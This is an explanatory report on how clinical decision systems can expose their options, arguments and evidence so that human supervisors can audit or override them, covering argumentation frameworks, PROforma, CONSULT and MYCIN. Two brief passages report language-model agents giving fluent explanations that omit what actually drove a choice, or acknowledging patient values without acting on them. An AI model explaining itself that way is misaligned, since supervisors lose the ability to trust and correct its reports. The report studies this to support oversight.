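# Reporting and explanation in clinical decision systems: letting a human supervisor audit the reasons for a choice

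## What does a supervisor need to know about a clinical decision system's choices?

A clinical decision system is software that recommends or makes choices about a patient's diagnosis, tests or treatment. Researchers have built such systems since the 1960s, first using tables of probabilities, then collections of rules, and more recently programs that learn from data. Whatever the design, a human supervisor answers for the decisions and can accept, change or stop what the system proposes, either at the time or on later review. How well the supervisor can do this depends on what the system reports about its choices.

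In *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran their system, Decision2Care, on the hospital records of a patient who arrived at an emergency department with pain in the upper right abdomen shortly after an operation to remove the gallbladder. Based on the history alone, the system gave a probability of 0.89 to cholecystitis (inflammation of the gallbladder) and 0.05 to pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the arteries of the lung). The probability of embolism, the correct diagnosis, rose to 0.45 after a CT scan of the abdomen and to 0.96 after a CT scan of the chest.

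Midway through that work-up, the system recommends a chest scan for a patient with abdominal pain. To judge this recommendation, the responsible clinician would need to know that embolism is a real possibility, what the other possibilities are, which finding raised the probability of embolism from 0.05 to 0.45, and what a chest scan could settle. The clinician would also need to know that the system's first guess was gallbladder inflammation, which the patient's earlier gallbladder removal all but ruled out. Because the final answer was right, a clinician who saw only that answer would not learn about the poor first guess.

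In this report, an option is one of the alternative diagnoses, tests or treatments considered in a decision. An argument is a reason for or against an option, together with its grounds, which are the patient data, general knowledge and assumptions the reason is based on.

### Kinds of system, and three positions for a supervisor

A rule-based system applies statements written by experts, for example that weight loss in an elderly patient may mean cancer. A statistical system combines probabilities. *Toward Normative Expert Systems* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani, 1992) describes Pathfinder, a program for diagnosing lymph-node disease that weighed more than 130 features against more than 60 diseases. It used over 14,000 probabilities, most of them an expert's estimates. A neural network adjusts a very large set of numerical weights until its outputs match the known answers in example cases,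 and no single weight corresponds to a medical reason. A language-model agent uses a large language model to work through a case in steps, requesting information and proposing actions. One such agent, MIRA, questions a simulated patient and orders tests and treatments in a virtual health record.

These designs differ in what they can easily report. A rule-based program can list the rules it applied, and a statistical one can print its probabilities. A neural network can show only its arithmetic unless its builders add another way to report its choices. A language-model agent writes fluent paragraphs, but how they relate to its choice is an open question. Decision2Care is a hybrid. It works in steps like an agent, but its model returns a probability for every option instead of text, and fixed rules turn those probabilities into actions.

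A supervisor's needs also depend on when they review the choice. A clinician deciding now has little time and wants to know what to do. In interviews for *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of decision support in medical emergencies, some clinicians found a risk level alone hard to use. One imagined seeing a "medium risk" label and asked, "is it recommended, or is it not?" But participants also wanted to be free to ignore bad advice, and worried about the legal consequences if the health record kept their disagreement. Intensive-care staff interviewed for *Exploring the Requirements of Clinicians for Explainable AI Decision Support Systems* (2024) preferred "options available to you" to an order, though one doctor feared considering only the three options on the screen and missing others.

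A senior clinician who reviews proposals has more time but did not meet the patient. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes this arrangement for g-AMIE, a Google system that takes a patient's history by text chat and may not give individual medical advice. The overseeing physician receives a structured note with findings, assessment and plan, the full transcript of the conversation, and a draft message to the patient. The physician can edit the note and the message, approve the advice, or ask for a follow-up consultation instead, and stays accountable for the decision. The transcript lets the physician check the note against what the patient typed. But in one real output reproduced in the paper, the note did not mention that the next steps might require hospital care, and a reviewer could catch that only by knowing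 what the note should have included.

A committee that examines harm afterwards has the most time to review a decision but the least access to how it was made. Bao and colleagues note that at morbidity and mortality conferences, where clinicians review missed diagnoses and deaths, they ask what the team knew at each step and why it did or did not order a test. The answers have to come from records made at the time, because everyone at the conference already knows how the case ended.

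Supervisors in one programme can move between these positions. In Utah, an AI system from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions, so it makes decisions as well as recommendations. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that 192 drugs are eligible, for conditions such as hypertension, diabetes and depression. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* bars the system from issuing new prescriptions, handling controlled substances or changing treatment plans. According to Healthesystems, a pharmacy-benefits company, physicians check renewals for the first 250 patients before the pharmacy receives them. For the next 1,000 patients, they review every decision afterwards. A physician in this later phase can still find a bad renewal, but the patient may already be taking the drug.

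Doctors objected partly because of that prospect. Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, reported in July that 11 members of the state's medical licensing board had asked Utah to halt the programme, and that one of the disputes was over whether doctors should be able to veto the system. The state expanded the programme instead. By October, Bruce (2026), in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, described pilots by three more companies.

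### Four requirements

John Fox and Paul Krause, then at the Imperial Cancer Research Fund in London, wrote *Qualitative frameworks for decision support* (1992) amid growing fear of badly designed decision systems, including fear of catastrophes whose causes nobody could establish. They named four requirements for an acceptable system.

- Robustness: the system makes or recommends good decisions, by some stated criterion of "good", and its performance declines gracefully when conditions are poor.
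- Flexibility: it copes with the way clinical decisions come in bundles. A clinician who asks what is wrong with a patient is also asking which tests to order, which actions are possible, and whether a decision is necessary at all.
- Accountability: if a decision leads to an error, people can establish the reasons for it, and a skilled human supervisor can intervene.
- Soundness: a developed and justified theory underpins the design of the critical parts.

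Neither tradition of the day met all four. Statistical systems had a sound theory, and their performance declined gradually as data got worse, but somebody had to specify the decision, its options and the relevant information in advance. Rule-based expert systems were more flexible, but they could fail without warning on a case their rules did not cover, and they had no general theory of what a decision is. Explanation was supposed to be their main strength, but by 1992, Fox and Krause report, researchers had largely given up the idea that showing users the rules behind a recommendation would make it intelligible, since users also needed the justification for the rules.

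Accountability is the requirement that bears most directly on reporting. Fox and Krause allow the account to take the form of explanations, audit trails or something else, provided that people can understand it well enough to assign credit or blame. A complete printout of a neural network's arithmetic would let an engineer reproduce an error but would fail this test, because no clinician could tell from it whether the fault lay in a wrong laboratory value, a false piece of medical knowledge or a bad way of weighing the two. The other half of the requirement is intervention, for which the supervisor needs the account while the decision is still open and a working means of changing it. Because the supervisor is skilled in medicine, the account can be technical about disease, but it cannot assume that the reader knows how the software works.

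More than thirty years later, *Responsible Integration of AI in Cancer Genomics* (2026) takes nearly the same position: clinicians need to understand why the system recommends something, notice when its prediction should not be trusted, and have the power to contest or override the recommendation. A supervisor overrides a recommendation by rejecting or replacing it.

Fox and Krause also list what the system should be able to report to supervisors and auditors:

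- the options under consideration, and why each is there;
- the information that could bear on the choice;
- the conclusions, with the arguments and counter-arguments for them.

Their example is Fred Smith, a young man with stomach pain after meals and weight loss. The symptoms suggest gastric cancer or a gastric ulcer. His youth counts against both and suggests duodenal ulcer, which is more common in young patients. The system can give a supervisor this reason for including duodenal ulcer on the list. His appetite and an endoscopy are relevant because they help distinguish the diseases. A normal appetite, for example, would be evidence against cancer. The system can report that relevance before anyone has the results, which helps a committee that asks why nobody ordered a test.

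The list came from designers describing what their method, a formal system of reasoning for and against options, made possible. They did not test it on clinicians in that paper, and they are cautious about its intelligibility, saying only that it "appears to offer" a natural approach.

### The dispute over numbers

Behind the list lay a complaint. Classical decision theory has the decision maker attach a probability to each outcome an option might have, and a utility, which is a number for how good or bad that outcome would be. The best option is then the one with the highest expected utility:

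EU(option) = Σ P(outcome | option) × U(outcome)

Heckerman and colleagues illustrate the formula with a case. A pathologist puts the probability of mononucleosis, a benign infection, at 0.9, and of Hodgkin's disease, a cancer, at 0.1. The patient can start the harsh cancer treatment now or wait for clearer signs. Let D be the harm of delay to a patient who has the cancer and T the harm of treatment to one who does not. Treating now has the higher expected utility when 0.1 × D is greater than 0.9 × T, that is, when D is more than nine times T. The choice therefore depends on the ratio of D to T, and patients may disagree sharply about that ratio.

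A screen that showed only two expected utilities, with the larger one highlighted, would hide the ratio. Fox and Krause raised roughly this objection. They found probabilities and utilities "particularly obscure to practising clinicians" and thought it hard for a user to see what would follow from choosing something other than the mathematically preferred option. They also doubted the numbers' value, because collecting the probabilities can take years and there is no objective scale for pain or death. In a 1980 comparison by Fox and two colleagues, rules without numbers were about as accurate as a table of measured probabilities at diagnosing five gastrointestinal conditions, at around 70%.

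Fox and Krause acknowledge in a footnote that many decision theorists regard every alternative to expected utility as inferior. The case for the theory starts from consistency. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little to swap each item for the one they prefer, and end up with the original item and less money. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone who obeys a few consistency conditions must choose as if maximising expected utility.

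Cohen (1996), in *Is Expected Utility Theory Normative*, objected that an expectation is a long-run average and so seems out of place in a one-time decision with a real risk of death. Wakker, Timmermans and colleagues (1998), in *The Status of Preference Axioms in Expected Utility*, replied that the theory applies primarily to single decisions and should be the normative basis for medical ones. They noted, however, that its conditions establish only that decisions should be based on probabilities and utilities, not what values these should take.

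Practical evidence also favored probabilities. The Pathfinder team switched the program from a rival scheme for combining evidence to simple probabilities without telling their expert, who exclaimed that its diagnoses had improved. A later formal study also found an improvement, although it measured accuracy by agreement with the expert. *Decision Analysis and Expert Systems* (Henrion, Breese and Horvitz, 1991) describes a comparison of six schemes. Most did well on strong, consistent evidence, but on weak or conflicting evidence the non-probabilistic ones sometimes did no better than random guessing. This may be compatible with Fox's 1980 result, since crude rules can be enough when the findings all point the same way, but those are not the cases where a supervisor most needs help.

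The two camps were closer on the charge of obscurity than their quarrel suggests. Henrion and colleagues cite a slogan of practising decision analysts, "insight, not numbers", and think that an analyst who only gives the client expected utilities is unlikely to be effective. The client needs to understand why one decision is better than the others and which assumptions that result depends on. So a system that chooses by expected utility should still give its supervisor reasons. In the Hodgkin's case, it could report the nine-to-one ratio in a sentence, and the clinician could ask the patient about it.

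The system should also report whose utilities it used. Pathfinder's utilities came from one person, its pathology expert Bharat Nathwani. Because patients' preferences differ, Heckerman and colleagues favoured having the program recommend only further observations, since those preferences did not affect that advice.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes expected utility as still the prevailing theory of this kind of rationality. It also lists four major challenges to the theory, including goods that people cannot compare and probabilities that nobody can state precisely. *Many faces of rationality* (Djulbegovic and Elqayam, 2017) suggests that expected utility may suit policy decisions best, and that other models may serve better when an individual patient's circumstances matter more.

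### Explanation, record and audit

An explanation is an account of why the system chose as it did, made for a particular reader. A decision record stores the information the system had, the options it evaluated and the actions it took at each step, along with how the supervisor responded. In an audit, people check records and explanations against a standard. Ideally, these people come from outside the organisation that made the decisions.

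Having one of these does not guarantee the others. *Holding AI to Account* (2022) describes a breast-screening tool that marked suspicious areas on a mammogram and gave no reasons. A hospital could have stored every mark and still had no explanation, and radiologists who disagreed with a mark had to work out for themselves why it should be ignored. Language-model agents explain their decisions at length, but Bao and colleagues warn that the explanation may leave out the findings that led to the decision. Their own system logs each question, the patient information available when the model answered it, the probability of every option and the rule that turned the probabilities into an action. A reviewer can see from this log, for example, that a chest scan changed the probability of embolism. The log does not include the medical reasoning that connects the scan to the disease, so the reviewer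 has to supply it.

A faithful explanation states what actually produced the choice. An explanation can sound right without doing this, and the difference is easy to miss. In the experiments in *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026), four language models acknowledged the patient's stated values every time, but their recommendations changed only modestly in response, according to the models' own ratings.

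Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions, either by following wrong advice or by missing what the machine did not flag. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* notes that it is more likely when workload is high, tasks are complex and time is short. These conditions are typical of most emergency departments.

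## How can a system set out its options and the arguments for and against each?

A program can make its choices using explicit options and arguments, so that the supervisor can read the same material the program used. Fox and Krause designed their model of a decision this way. It starts from a goal, such as explaining or relieving a patient's pain. If the program finds only one acceptable solution, it adopts it. Finding two or more creates what Fox and Krause call a dilemma, and the program then looks for information that would favour one of them.

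For each dilemma, the program keeps a record with five parts:

- a description of the dilemma;
- a network of links from items of information, such as symptoms and test results, to options;
- a label on each link, giving the force of that argument;
- the merit of each option, which is the combined value of the arguments that bear on it;
- the result, which stays "open" until an option satisfies the rule for deciding.

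The program also records whether work on the decision is active, suspended or finished, and what kind of decision it is, since a diagnosis calls for different information from a choice of treatment.

### How the program builds an argument

Fox and Krause write the construction of an argument like this:

Theory ∪ Data ⊢ (Proposition, Grounds)

The theory is general medical knowledge, written as facts and rules in formal logic. The data are the program's information about this patient. The symbol ∪ combines the two, and ⊢ means the program can derive what is on the right from what is on the left. The proposition is a claim, for example that a certain disease is a possible diagnosis. The grounds are the rules, data and assumptions used in the derivation, and sometimes the complete proof.

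Fred Smith is a young man with weight loss and stomach pain after meals. The theory includes the generalisation that duodenal ulcer is more common among young patients, and the data include his age. The program derives from these that he may have a duodenal ulcer, and it stores the generalisation and his age as grounds. Duodenal ulcer was not yet among the options, so the program also adds it to the list.

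A system that reasons with arguments treats each new proof of a claim as further grounds for believing it more or less, whereas in ordinary logic one proof settles the claim and a second adds nothing. Such a system can also hold arguments for and against the same claim, although ordinary logic cannot normally tolerate a contradiction. This is useful in medicine, where knowledge changes quickly and large collections of it usually contain inconsistencies.

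Next, the program labels the argument. The label can be a number, such as a probability, or just a direction, which shows whether the argument raises or lowers belief in the option. Fred's case uses only directions. *Towards a general model for argumentation services*, by Fox, Black and colleagues, also describes four labels: confirming, supporting, opposing and excluding. A confirming or excluding argument outranks any number of supporting or opposing arguments.

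Because the program stores the grounds, it can also build meta-arguments, which are arguments about the credibility of other arguments:

Metatheory ∪ Args ⊢ ((Proposition, Grounds, Label), MGrounds, MLabel)

Args stands for the arguments the program already has, and the metatheory is knowledge about what makes an argument trustworthy. The output is one of the existing arguments with a label for its credibility (MLabel) and the grounds for that label (MGrounds). If Fred turned out to be on a diet, his weight loss would be poor evidence of cancer, and a meta-argument could discount it. This lets Fox and Krause treat some arguments as stronger than others without assigning numbers to them. But somebody has to write the metatheory, and their paper gives no example of one for medicine.

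### Counting Fred Smith's arguments

An aggregation rule combines the arguments about an option into an overall judgement of its merit. The simplest rule Fox and Krause mention takes the proportion of arguments that support the option. Fox, Cooper and Glasspool (2013), in *A Canonical Theory of Dynamic Decision-Making*, mention what they call the Bentham rule, which adds up the reasons for and the reasons against and takes the difference.

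Neither paper scores Fred's options. The table below adds that calculation, applying both rules to the four findings available before his endoscopy and counting each finding as one argument.

| Option | For | Against | Share supporting | For minus against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gastric cancer | pain, weight loss | youth, normal appetite | 2 of 4 = 0.5 | 0 |
| Gastric ulcer | pain, weight loss | youth | 2 of 3 = 0.67 | +1 |
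| Duodenal ulcer | youth | none | 1 of 1 = 1.0 | +1 |

Ranking the diagnoses by the share of arguments that support them puts duodenal ulcer first with a perfect score, although it has the least evidence. Its only argument is Fred's age, which applies equally to every other young patient. One supporting argument out of one gives the same share as ten out of ten. Subtracting the arguments against each diagnosis from the arguments for it puts the two ulcers level, so two reasonable rules rank the diagnoses differently from the same arguments.

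A supervisor who saw only the score of 1.0 might take it for near certainty, but seeing the arguments would reveal that it is based on age alone. Because each argument is listed with the finding it uses, the supervisor might also notice that none links Fred's pain to duodenal ulcer. Fox and Krause leave this argument out of their account of the case, although they remark elsewhere in the paper that gastric and duodenal ulcers have similar symptoms. Adding it would raise the difference to +2 and leave the share at 1.0.

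In the story, the program orders the endoscopy and suspends the decision for a few days. The result is completely negative. If the program counted this as one more argument against each disease, both ulcers would score 0.5 and cancer 0.4, which is absurd if the test would have revealed any of them. Fox and Krause therefore let the endoscopy rule out the diseases, which the "excluding" label can express formally. The program concludes that Fred has no organic disease (no physical abnormality that explains his symptoms), although this was not one of the original options, and prescribes antacids.

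### When may the program decide?

Fox and Krause suggest that a program should act on the best option only if no further information would change the ranking. They do not want it to decide as soon as some option's merit passes a threshold, because a chance run of findings can push an option over the threshold and later findings can reverse the ranking.

To apply this to Fred, the program works out how each possible result for the items it does not yet know would change the table. An endoscopy could reveal a gastric ulcer or a cancer, which would displace duodenal ulcer from the top, so the ranking stays open whatever the current score.

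Another possible condition is that a diagnosis should explain all the observed symptoms. Duodenal ulcer fails this too while the only argument for it is Fred's age. The program can sometimes stop without choosing a diagnosis. H2-antagonists, which reduce stomach acid, are effective against both kinds of ulcer. If the two ulcers were the only options left, the program could generate an argument that the difference between them does not matter.

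Taken literally, the stricter rule could postpone a decision for as long as another informative test exists. Fox and colleagues relaxed it in 2013 so that the program may also commit to a decision if obtaining the missing information would cost more than a wrong decision would. This comparison is rough because a wrong decision is only a possibility, so its cost should be weighted by its probability, and the method was meant to work when good probabilities are unavailable. Fox and Krause had admitted that nobody understood well when a set of arguments should be persuasive enough, and that the answer might differ between kinds of decision.

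A program can still report what is missing and leave the judgement to people. *Delivering clinical decision support services* (Fox, Glasspool and colleagues, 2010) describes MDT Suite, developed for meetings about colon cancer patients at the John Radcliffe Hospital in Oxford. It looks for arguments that lack a piece of data and lists how each could affect the decision. Cancer teams may review more than 20 patients in about an hour, so they need to know which gaps could alter a treatment, not just which fields in the record are empty.

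### PROforma

Fox's group turned the model into a computer language, PROforma, in which authors describe a clinical process as a set of tasks. Enquiries collect data, decisions choose between options, actions prompt someone to do something, and plans group the other tasks. *Leveraging workflow control patterns in the domain of clinical practice guidelines* explains that, for each decision, the process's author must list the options, called candidates, and the arguments for or against them. The author must also specify whether the decision allows one candidate or several.

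An argument in PROforma is a logical condition with a direction or a strength, and it counts when the patient's data make the condition true. Each candidate option can also have a rule for when to recommend it. If the designers configure the system to work by itself, the same kind of rule commits the system to that option automatically. A supervisor therefore needs to know both the rules and the configuration, because the same description of a decision can produce either advice or an action.

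OpenClinical, which documents a current version of the language, lists the functions that authors can use in these conditions. For Fred, an author might write:

- argument against gastric cancer, active when `age < 40`
- recommend duodenal ulcer when `is_known('endoscopy') && net_support('duodenal_ulcer') > 0`

`net_support` adds up the active arguments for a candidate, and `is_known` checks whether a value is available. The second rule prevents the system from recommending duodenal ulcer before the endoscopy result is in. This partly meets the stricter rule, but only because the author knew that endoscopy mattered. The expression would not detect that some other test could change the ranking.

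Missing data can mislead the supervisor here as well. If an argument's condition refers to an unknown test result, the condition is not true, so the system does not count the argument. An empty list of arguments against an option may therefore mean either that the evidence is favourable or that nobody has done the test, and the screen should show which.

Fox, Black and colleagues show a PROforma application that helps a clinician choose imaging for a patient with suspected breast cancer. The top panel lists the options and marks each as recommended or excluded. Opening an option shows the arguments for and against it, and opening an argument shows the published evidence behind it. This lets a busy clinician read only the top panel and a reviewer with more time go on to the studies.

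Sutton, Taylor and Earle (2006), in *Evaluation of PROforma as a language for implementing medical guidelines*, used PROforma for a service in which pharmacists measured patients' blood pressure. The program advised whether a patient should come back in two, four or eight weeks, needed a change of medication, or had to see a doctor urgently. They found arguments well suited to explanation. Each has a short caption and a longer description, and the wording can change with the patient's data.

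But they also found that each argument belongs to a single option. If the same finding counts for one option and against another, the author has to write the argument twice, and may later correct one copy and forget the other. A supervisor could then see two arguments from the same finding that no longer agree. The language also had no way to state that two actions exclude each other, so it could not prevent a faulty guideline from recommending that a patient both return in eight weeks and see a doctor urgently.

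Authors have continued to use PROforma. *Rapid translation of clinical guidelines into executable knowledge* describes its use for COVID-19 guidance, where rules again serve as arguments for and against competing options.

### Arguments that attack other arguments

Some objections attack another argument, as when Fred's diet undermines the inference from his weight loss to cancer. Counting arguments for and against misses this, because it treats an objection as one more item on the negative side. An argumentation framework, introduced by the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung in 1995, represents these attacks directly, as a network in which each point is an argument and each arrow means that one argument attacks another.

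The program then works out which arguments to accept. A set of arguments defends an argument if its members attack every attacker of that argument. The most cautious answer is the grounded extension, the smallest set that contains exactly the arguments it defends. To find it, the program accepts the arguments that nothing attacks, discards whatever they attack, accepts any arguments that now have no attackers left, and repeats until nothing changes.

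Kökciyan, Sassoon and colleagues illustrate this with a disagreement in *Towards an Argumentation System for Supporting Patients in Self-Managing their Chronic Conditions*. A general practitioner (GP) tells a patient, Eric, that his test results show an earlier mini-stroke. Eric replies that he did not have one, because he does not feel as if he did. The two arguments attack each other and no other argument defends either, so the grounded extension is empty. To break the tie, the program needs a further argument that the GP's argument is stronger. This new argument defeats Eric's attack on the GP's argument, so the GP's argument is accepted.

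The example comes from the design of CONSULT, a system meant to help people who have had a stroke manage their blood pressure. Its knowledge comes from the patient's record and from a guideline by NICE, the body that issues clinical guidance in England, which the designers translated into logical rules. CONSULT generates its arguments from an argument scheme, a template with blanks for the details:

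- Given the patient facts F,
- and in order to realise the goal G,
- treatment T promotes the goal G.
- Therefore, treatment T should be considered.

Each scheme has critical questions, which are standard ways of challenging an argument of that form. In the fuller version from *Argumentation schemes for clinical decision support* (Sassoon, Kökciyan and colleagues, 2021), the questions are whether the treatment has already failed in this patient, whether it has caused side effects, whether anything in the patient's situation rules it out, and whether there are alternatives. An unfavourable answer creates a counter-argument, and most kinds of counter-argument have critical questions of their own.

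In one case, a 60-year-old woman named Rachel has high blood pressure and has had a stroke. The guideline recommends a calcium-channel blocker, a drug that relaxes the blood vessels, for patients her age. A few days later she comes back with a headache. The program builds an argument that the drug causes a harmful side effect, which attacks the argument for the drug, and it proposes a thiazide-like diuretic instead. The GP must then answer a critical question about whether something else could explain the headache. If the GP thinks the drug is to blame, the diuretic is preferred. If not, the GP's judgement defeats the side-effect argument, and the original drug becomes acceptable again.

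The report shows the GP which judgement the recommendation depends on. It can also expose a flaw in the program, which presents the two drugs as equal alternatives when the GP rejects the side effect. The guideline reserves the diuretic for patients who cannot take the first drug or who have heart failure or a high risk of it. A GP who knew the guideline could see from the arguments that the program had dropped this order of preference.

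### Whose preferences take precedence?

CONSULT's designers also worked through a conflict about treatment for Eric, who is 52 and overweight and has never taken medication for his blood pressure. He could change his lifestyle, or take a low or high dose of either an ACE inhibitor or an angiotensin receptor blocker. This earlier version of CONSULT also includes a question about cost, which eliminates both doses of the angiotensin receptor blocker because the system's data list the ACE inhibitor as cheaper and equally good.

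Three arguments remain. The arguments for the two doses attack each other, because Eric cannot take both. The argument for lifestyle changes attacks both of them, because Eric sees those changes as an alternative to drugs. He prefers lifestyle changes to either dose, while the GP prefers a drug to lifestyle changes and the high dose to the low one. The program represents each preference as an argument that attacks an arrow, but Eric's preferences contradict the GP's, so someone has to decide whose preferences take priority.

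If Eric's come first, only lifestyle changes survive. If the GP's come first, the high dose survives, but so do lifestyle changes, because nothing in the network attacks them. A GP who wanted to exclude them, perhaps because the patient was physically unable to change enough, would have to add an argument against them. In this case, whoever sets the order of precedence largely determines the treatment, so a supervisor should be able to see the order and who chose it.

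Another approach is to rank the purposes that arguments serve. Atkinson, Bench-Capon and Modgil, in *Argumentation for Decision Support*, assign each argument a value, such as safety, cost or efficacy. An attack fails if the decision maker ranks the attacked argument's value above the attacker's. Their example, not meant as real medical advice, is a 72-year-old in danger from blood clots. Three drugs could help, but each has an objection against it. Aspirin could cause an ulcer because the patient has a history of gastritis (inflammation of the stomach lining). Clopidogrel exceeds the hospital's budget. Streptokinase has a 30% chance of working at this age, and the program requires more than 75%.

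If safety and cost both rank above efficacy, the only argument left is for doing nothing, which is unacceptable. The hospital could exceed its budget or accept the risk of an ulcer, but the program first checks whether the objections hold. The objection to aspirin applies only if the patient is taking nothing to reduce stomach acid. The program therefore proposes adding a proton pump inhibitor, which reduces stomach acid and makes aspirin acceptable.

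A score for aspirin would not show that the recommendation holds only while the patient also takes the inhibitor. If another doctor later stops the inhibitor, the objection to aspirin returns. The chain of attacks contains this condition, and a good report would state it next to the recommendation.

Conflicts between guidelines are harder to handle. Patients with several chronic conditions fall under several guidelines at once, and these may conflict. Sassoon and colleagues give this as one reason for using argumentation, but leave such conflicts outside the scope of their paper. A framework can represent conflicting recommendations from two guidelines as arguments that attack each other. To resolve the conflict, a doctor or another source of knowledge has to supply an argument for preferring one guideline for the particular patient.

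Fox, Black and colleagues also combine attacking and counting, by first discarding the defeated arguments and then aggregating the rest. If a diet explained Fred's weight loss, for example, the program would drop weight loss as an argument for gastric cancer before scoring. Gastric cancer would then have one argument for and two against, and its share would fall from 0.5 to 0.33. The supervisor should still be able to see the discarded argument, because the program may be wrong that Fred was dieting.

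### Is it safe to give every argument the same weight?

Counting arguments is crude because it gives them all equal weight. In Fred's table, a normal appetite counts as much against cancer as his youth does. Still, methods without weights have often performed as well as methods with them. Besides the 1980 comparison of gastrointestinal diagnoses, Fox and Krause cite a 1990 study by O'Neil and Glowinski, which found a simple unweighted rule indistinguishable from a precise probabilistic calculation at identifying heart attack patients. In a 1991 computer simulation of diagnosis in gynaecology, Chard found that a qualitative method gave different results from a probabilistic one only when the diagnosis was rare. Fox and Krause also cite a classic 1979 paper by the psychologist Robyn Dawes on prediction formulas that do not use the best possible weights.

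A likely explanation is that much of the expertise goes into choosing the relevant findings and getting the direction of each one right. Counting arguments can mislead when one strong finding opposes several weak ones. Suppose one finding multiplies the odds of a disease by 20 and two others each halve them. If the findings are independent, the odds have risen fivefold, but the count is one argument for and two against. This fits the poor results of non-probabilistic schemes on conflicting evidence in the comparison that Henrion and colleagues described. Chard's exception also makes sense, because a plain count leaves out how common each disease is unless someone adds that as an argument. The usual numerical remedy is the weight of evidence, which measures how strongly each finding changes the odds.

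Fox, Glasspool and colleagues report that simple counting is "often highly effective" and that designers can add more precise numbers where needed. They give no figures for this, so the earlier comparisons are better support. Those comparisons mostly tested whether the top answer was right, and did not test whether clinicians could use the size of a score to judge how sure to be. A supervisor can reasonably use a count to rank options, but should not read 0.67 as a 67% chance of disease.

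Counting arguments also assumes that they are independent. Fred's pain comes after meals, so he may be losing weight because he eats less to avoid it. Pain and weight loss would then be largely one piece of evidence, counted twice in the table. If the two are merged, gastric ulcer has one argument for and one against, so its difference drops from +1 to 0 and it is no longer level with duodenal ulcer.

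The same thing happens when an author splits one medical fact into two rules, so a score depends partly on how finely the author divided the knowledge. A meta-argument could discount the repetition if the metatheory covered it. Otherwise the supervisor has to notice that two arguments have overlapping grounds, which is possible only if the system shows those grounds.

### Options that never appear

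A supervisor cannot tell from a list of arguments that the right option is missing. Fox and Krause's model partly solves this, because a new finding can add an option, as Fred's age added duodenal ulcer. PROforma does less, because the programs that ran the language could only retrieve options that somebody had already written, as Fox and colleagues acknowledged in 2013. If nobody had written "no organic disease" into the decision about Fred, the negative endoscopy would have counted against every diagnosis on the list without suggesting another.

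Small slips in the rules can have the same effect. The first-treatment rules that Sassoon and colleagues print from the CONSULT knowledge base cover patients under 55 and patients over 55, so a patient aged exactly 55 gets no option from them. The guideline's wording has the same gap, but Kökciyan and colleagues had closed it in their earlier version of the rules by writing "55 or over". An empty list would at least alert a supervisor, but a list with one option missing looks complete.

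Requiring a diagnosis to explain every symptom offers some protection against missing options, because a symptom that no option explains suggests that one has been left out. Consulting a source with different knowledge also helps. Fox and colleagues simulated a program with knowledge of heart disease that provisionally chose aspirin for an elderly woman with a suspected heart attack. It then consulted a second program, specialising in drug safety, which considered an extra option, found gastritis in the woman's record and preferred clopidogrel. The first program requested the reasons, added the argument about gastritis to its own and changed its preference. Human colleagues can do the same for a supervisor if the system lets them add an option and argue for it.

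### The cost of writing the knowledge

Using arguments can spare designers the work of collecting probabilities, but someone still has to write these theories, schemes and rules. Sassoon and colleagues drew their schemes from interviews with one GP, a process they call time-consuming. The same GP then checked the results on a small set of cases. This shows that the schemes captured that doctor's approach, but not that other doctors would agree with it. When they published, Sassoon and colleagues were preparing a comparison with a panel of GPs. They expect later projects to save effort by reusing the schemes, because a question such as "has this treatment failed before?" applies to much more than blood pressure treatment.

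The medical content is less reusable, and there is a lot of it. A breast cancer pathway that Fox's group modelled contains more than 65 clinical decision points, each with its own options and arguments.

Errors can also arise when an expert's knowledge is turned into a program. Sutton and colleagues found that PROforma had no standard way of drawing candidates and arguments on paper, so they discussed the guideline using ordinary software diagrams and translated these into PROforma afterwards. The decisions in the finished program did not match the choice points in the diagrams, which made usable explanations harder to produce. The mismatch also means that a clinician who approves such a diagram has not checked the arguments that will later appear on the screen.

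Finally, the knowledge goes out of date. Sassoon and colleagues refer readers to NICE's newer guideline on high blood pressure, NG136, but the rules they print come from its predecessor, CG127. An argument can be valid and still rest on advice that the issuing body has withdrawn, so its grounds should include the guideline's version and date.

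## How can a system show why a piece of information matters to the decision?

A supervisor who can see which findings an argument uses may still want to know why a finding matters. Before a result is in, the supervisor may want to know why the system is requesting it, and afterwards, how far it changed the choice. At either time, the supervisor may also want the medical knowledge that makes the finding relevant. For example, a program that sets the dose of a heart drug might request the patient's potassium level for a safety check. A low result might cut the dose by a quarter, and the medical reason might be that low potassium and the drug can both disturb the heart's rhythm. A program that can report one of these facts may be unable to report the other two.

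### MYCIN's WHY and HOW

MYCIN, a rule-based system developed at Stanford University in the 1970s, advised doctors on antibiotics for serious infections. It worked backwards from goals. To identify an organism, it looked for rules that could draw a conclusion about the organism's identity. If it had not yet established a condition in one of those rules, doing so became a new goal. It pursued each goal by trying more rules, asking the doctor, or both.

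*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a consultation in which MYCIN prompts a doctor to enter whether a patient caught an infection in hospital. When the doctor types WHY instead of answering, MYCIN replies that the answer will help determine the organism's category. It lists the facts already established, which are that the organism is rod-shaped, gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test) and able to grow with or without oxygen. It then prints the rule it is applying. If the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, there is "strongly suggestive evidence", with a strength of 0.8, that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes many gut bacteria. When the doctor types WHY again, MYCIN moves up one level and replies that the category will help identify the organism.

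HOW works in the opposite direction. When the doctor asks how MYCIN concluded that the organism can grow with or without oxygen, the program cites the rule it used. When the doctor asks about the staining result, it displays "You said so" and the number of the question. This lets a supervisor separate the program's inferences from facts that somebody typed in, perhaps wrongly.

To answer the WHY and HOW commands, MYCIN kept a tree of its goals, with the rules it had tried for each one and the reason any rule had failed. It could also use this record to explain why it had not reached a conclusion, by identifying what had blocked the relevant rules. WHY and HOW worked during the consultation, and a separate question-answering program also worked afterwards, when a reviewer might need it.

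### What the rules left out

MYCIN answered WHY by showing the rule that needed the information and the goal that the rule served, but it could not explain why the rule was true. William Clancey discovered how much this left out when he built GUIDON, a program that used MYCIN's rules to teach medical students.

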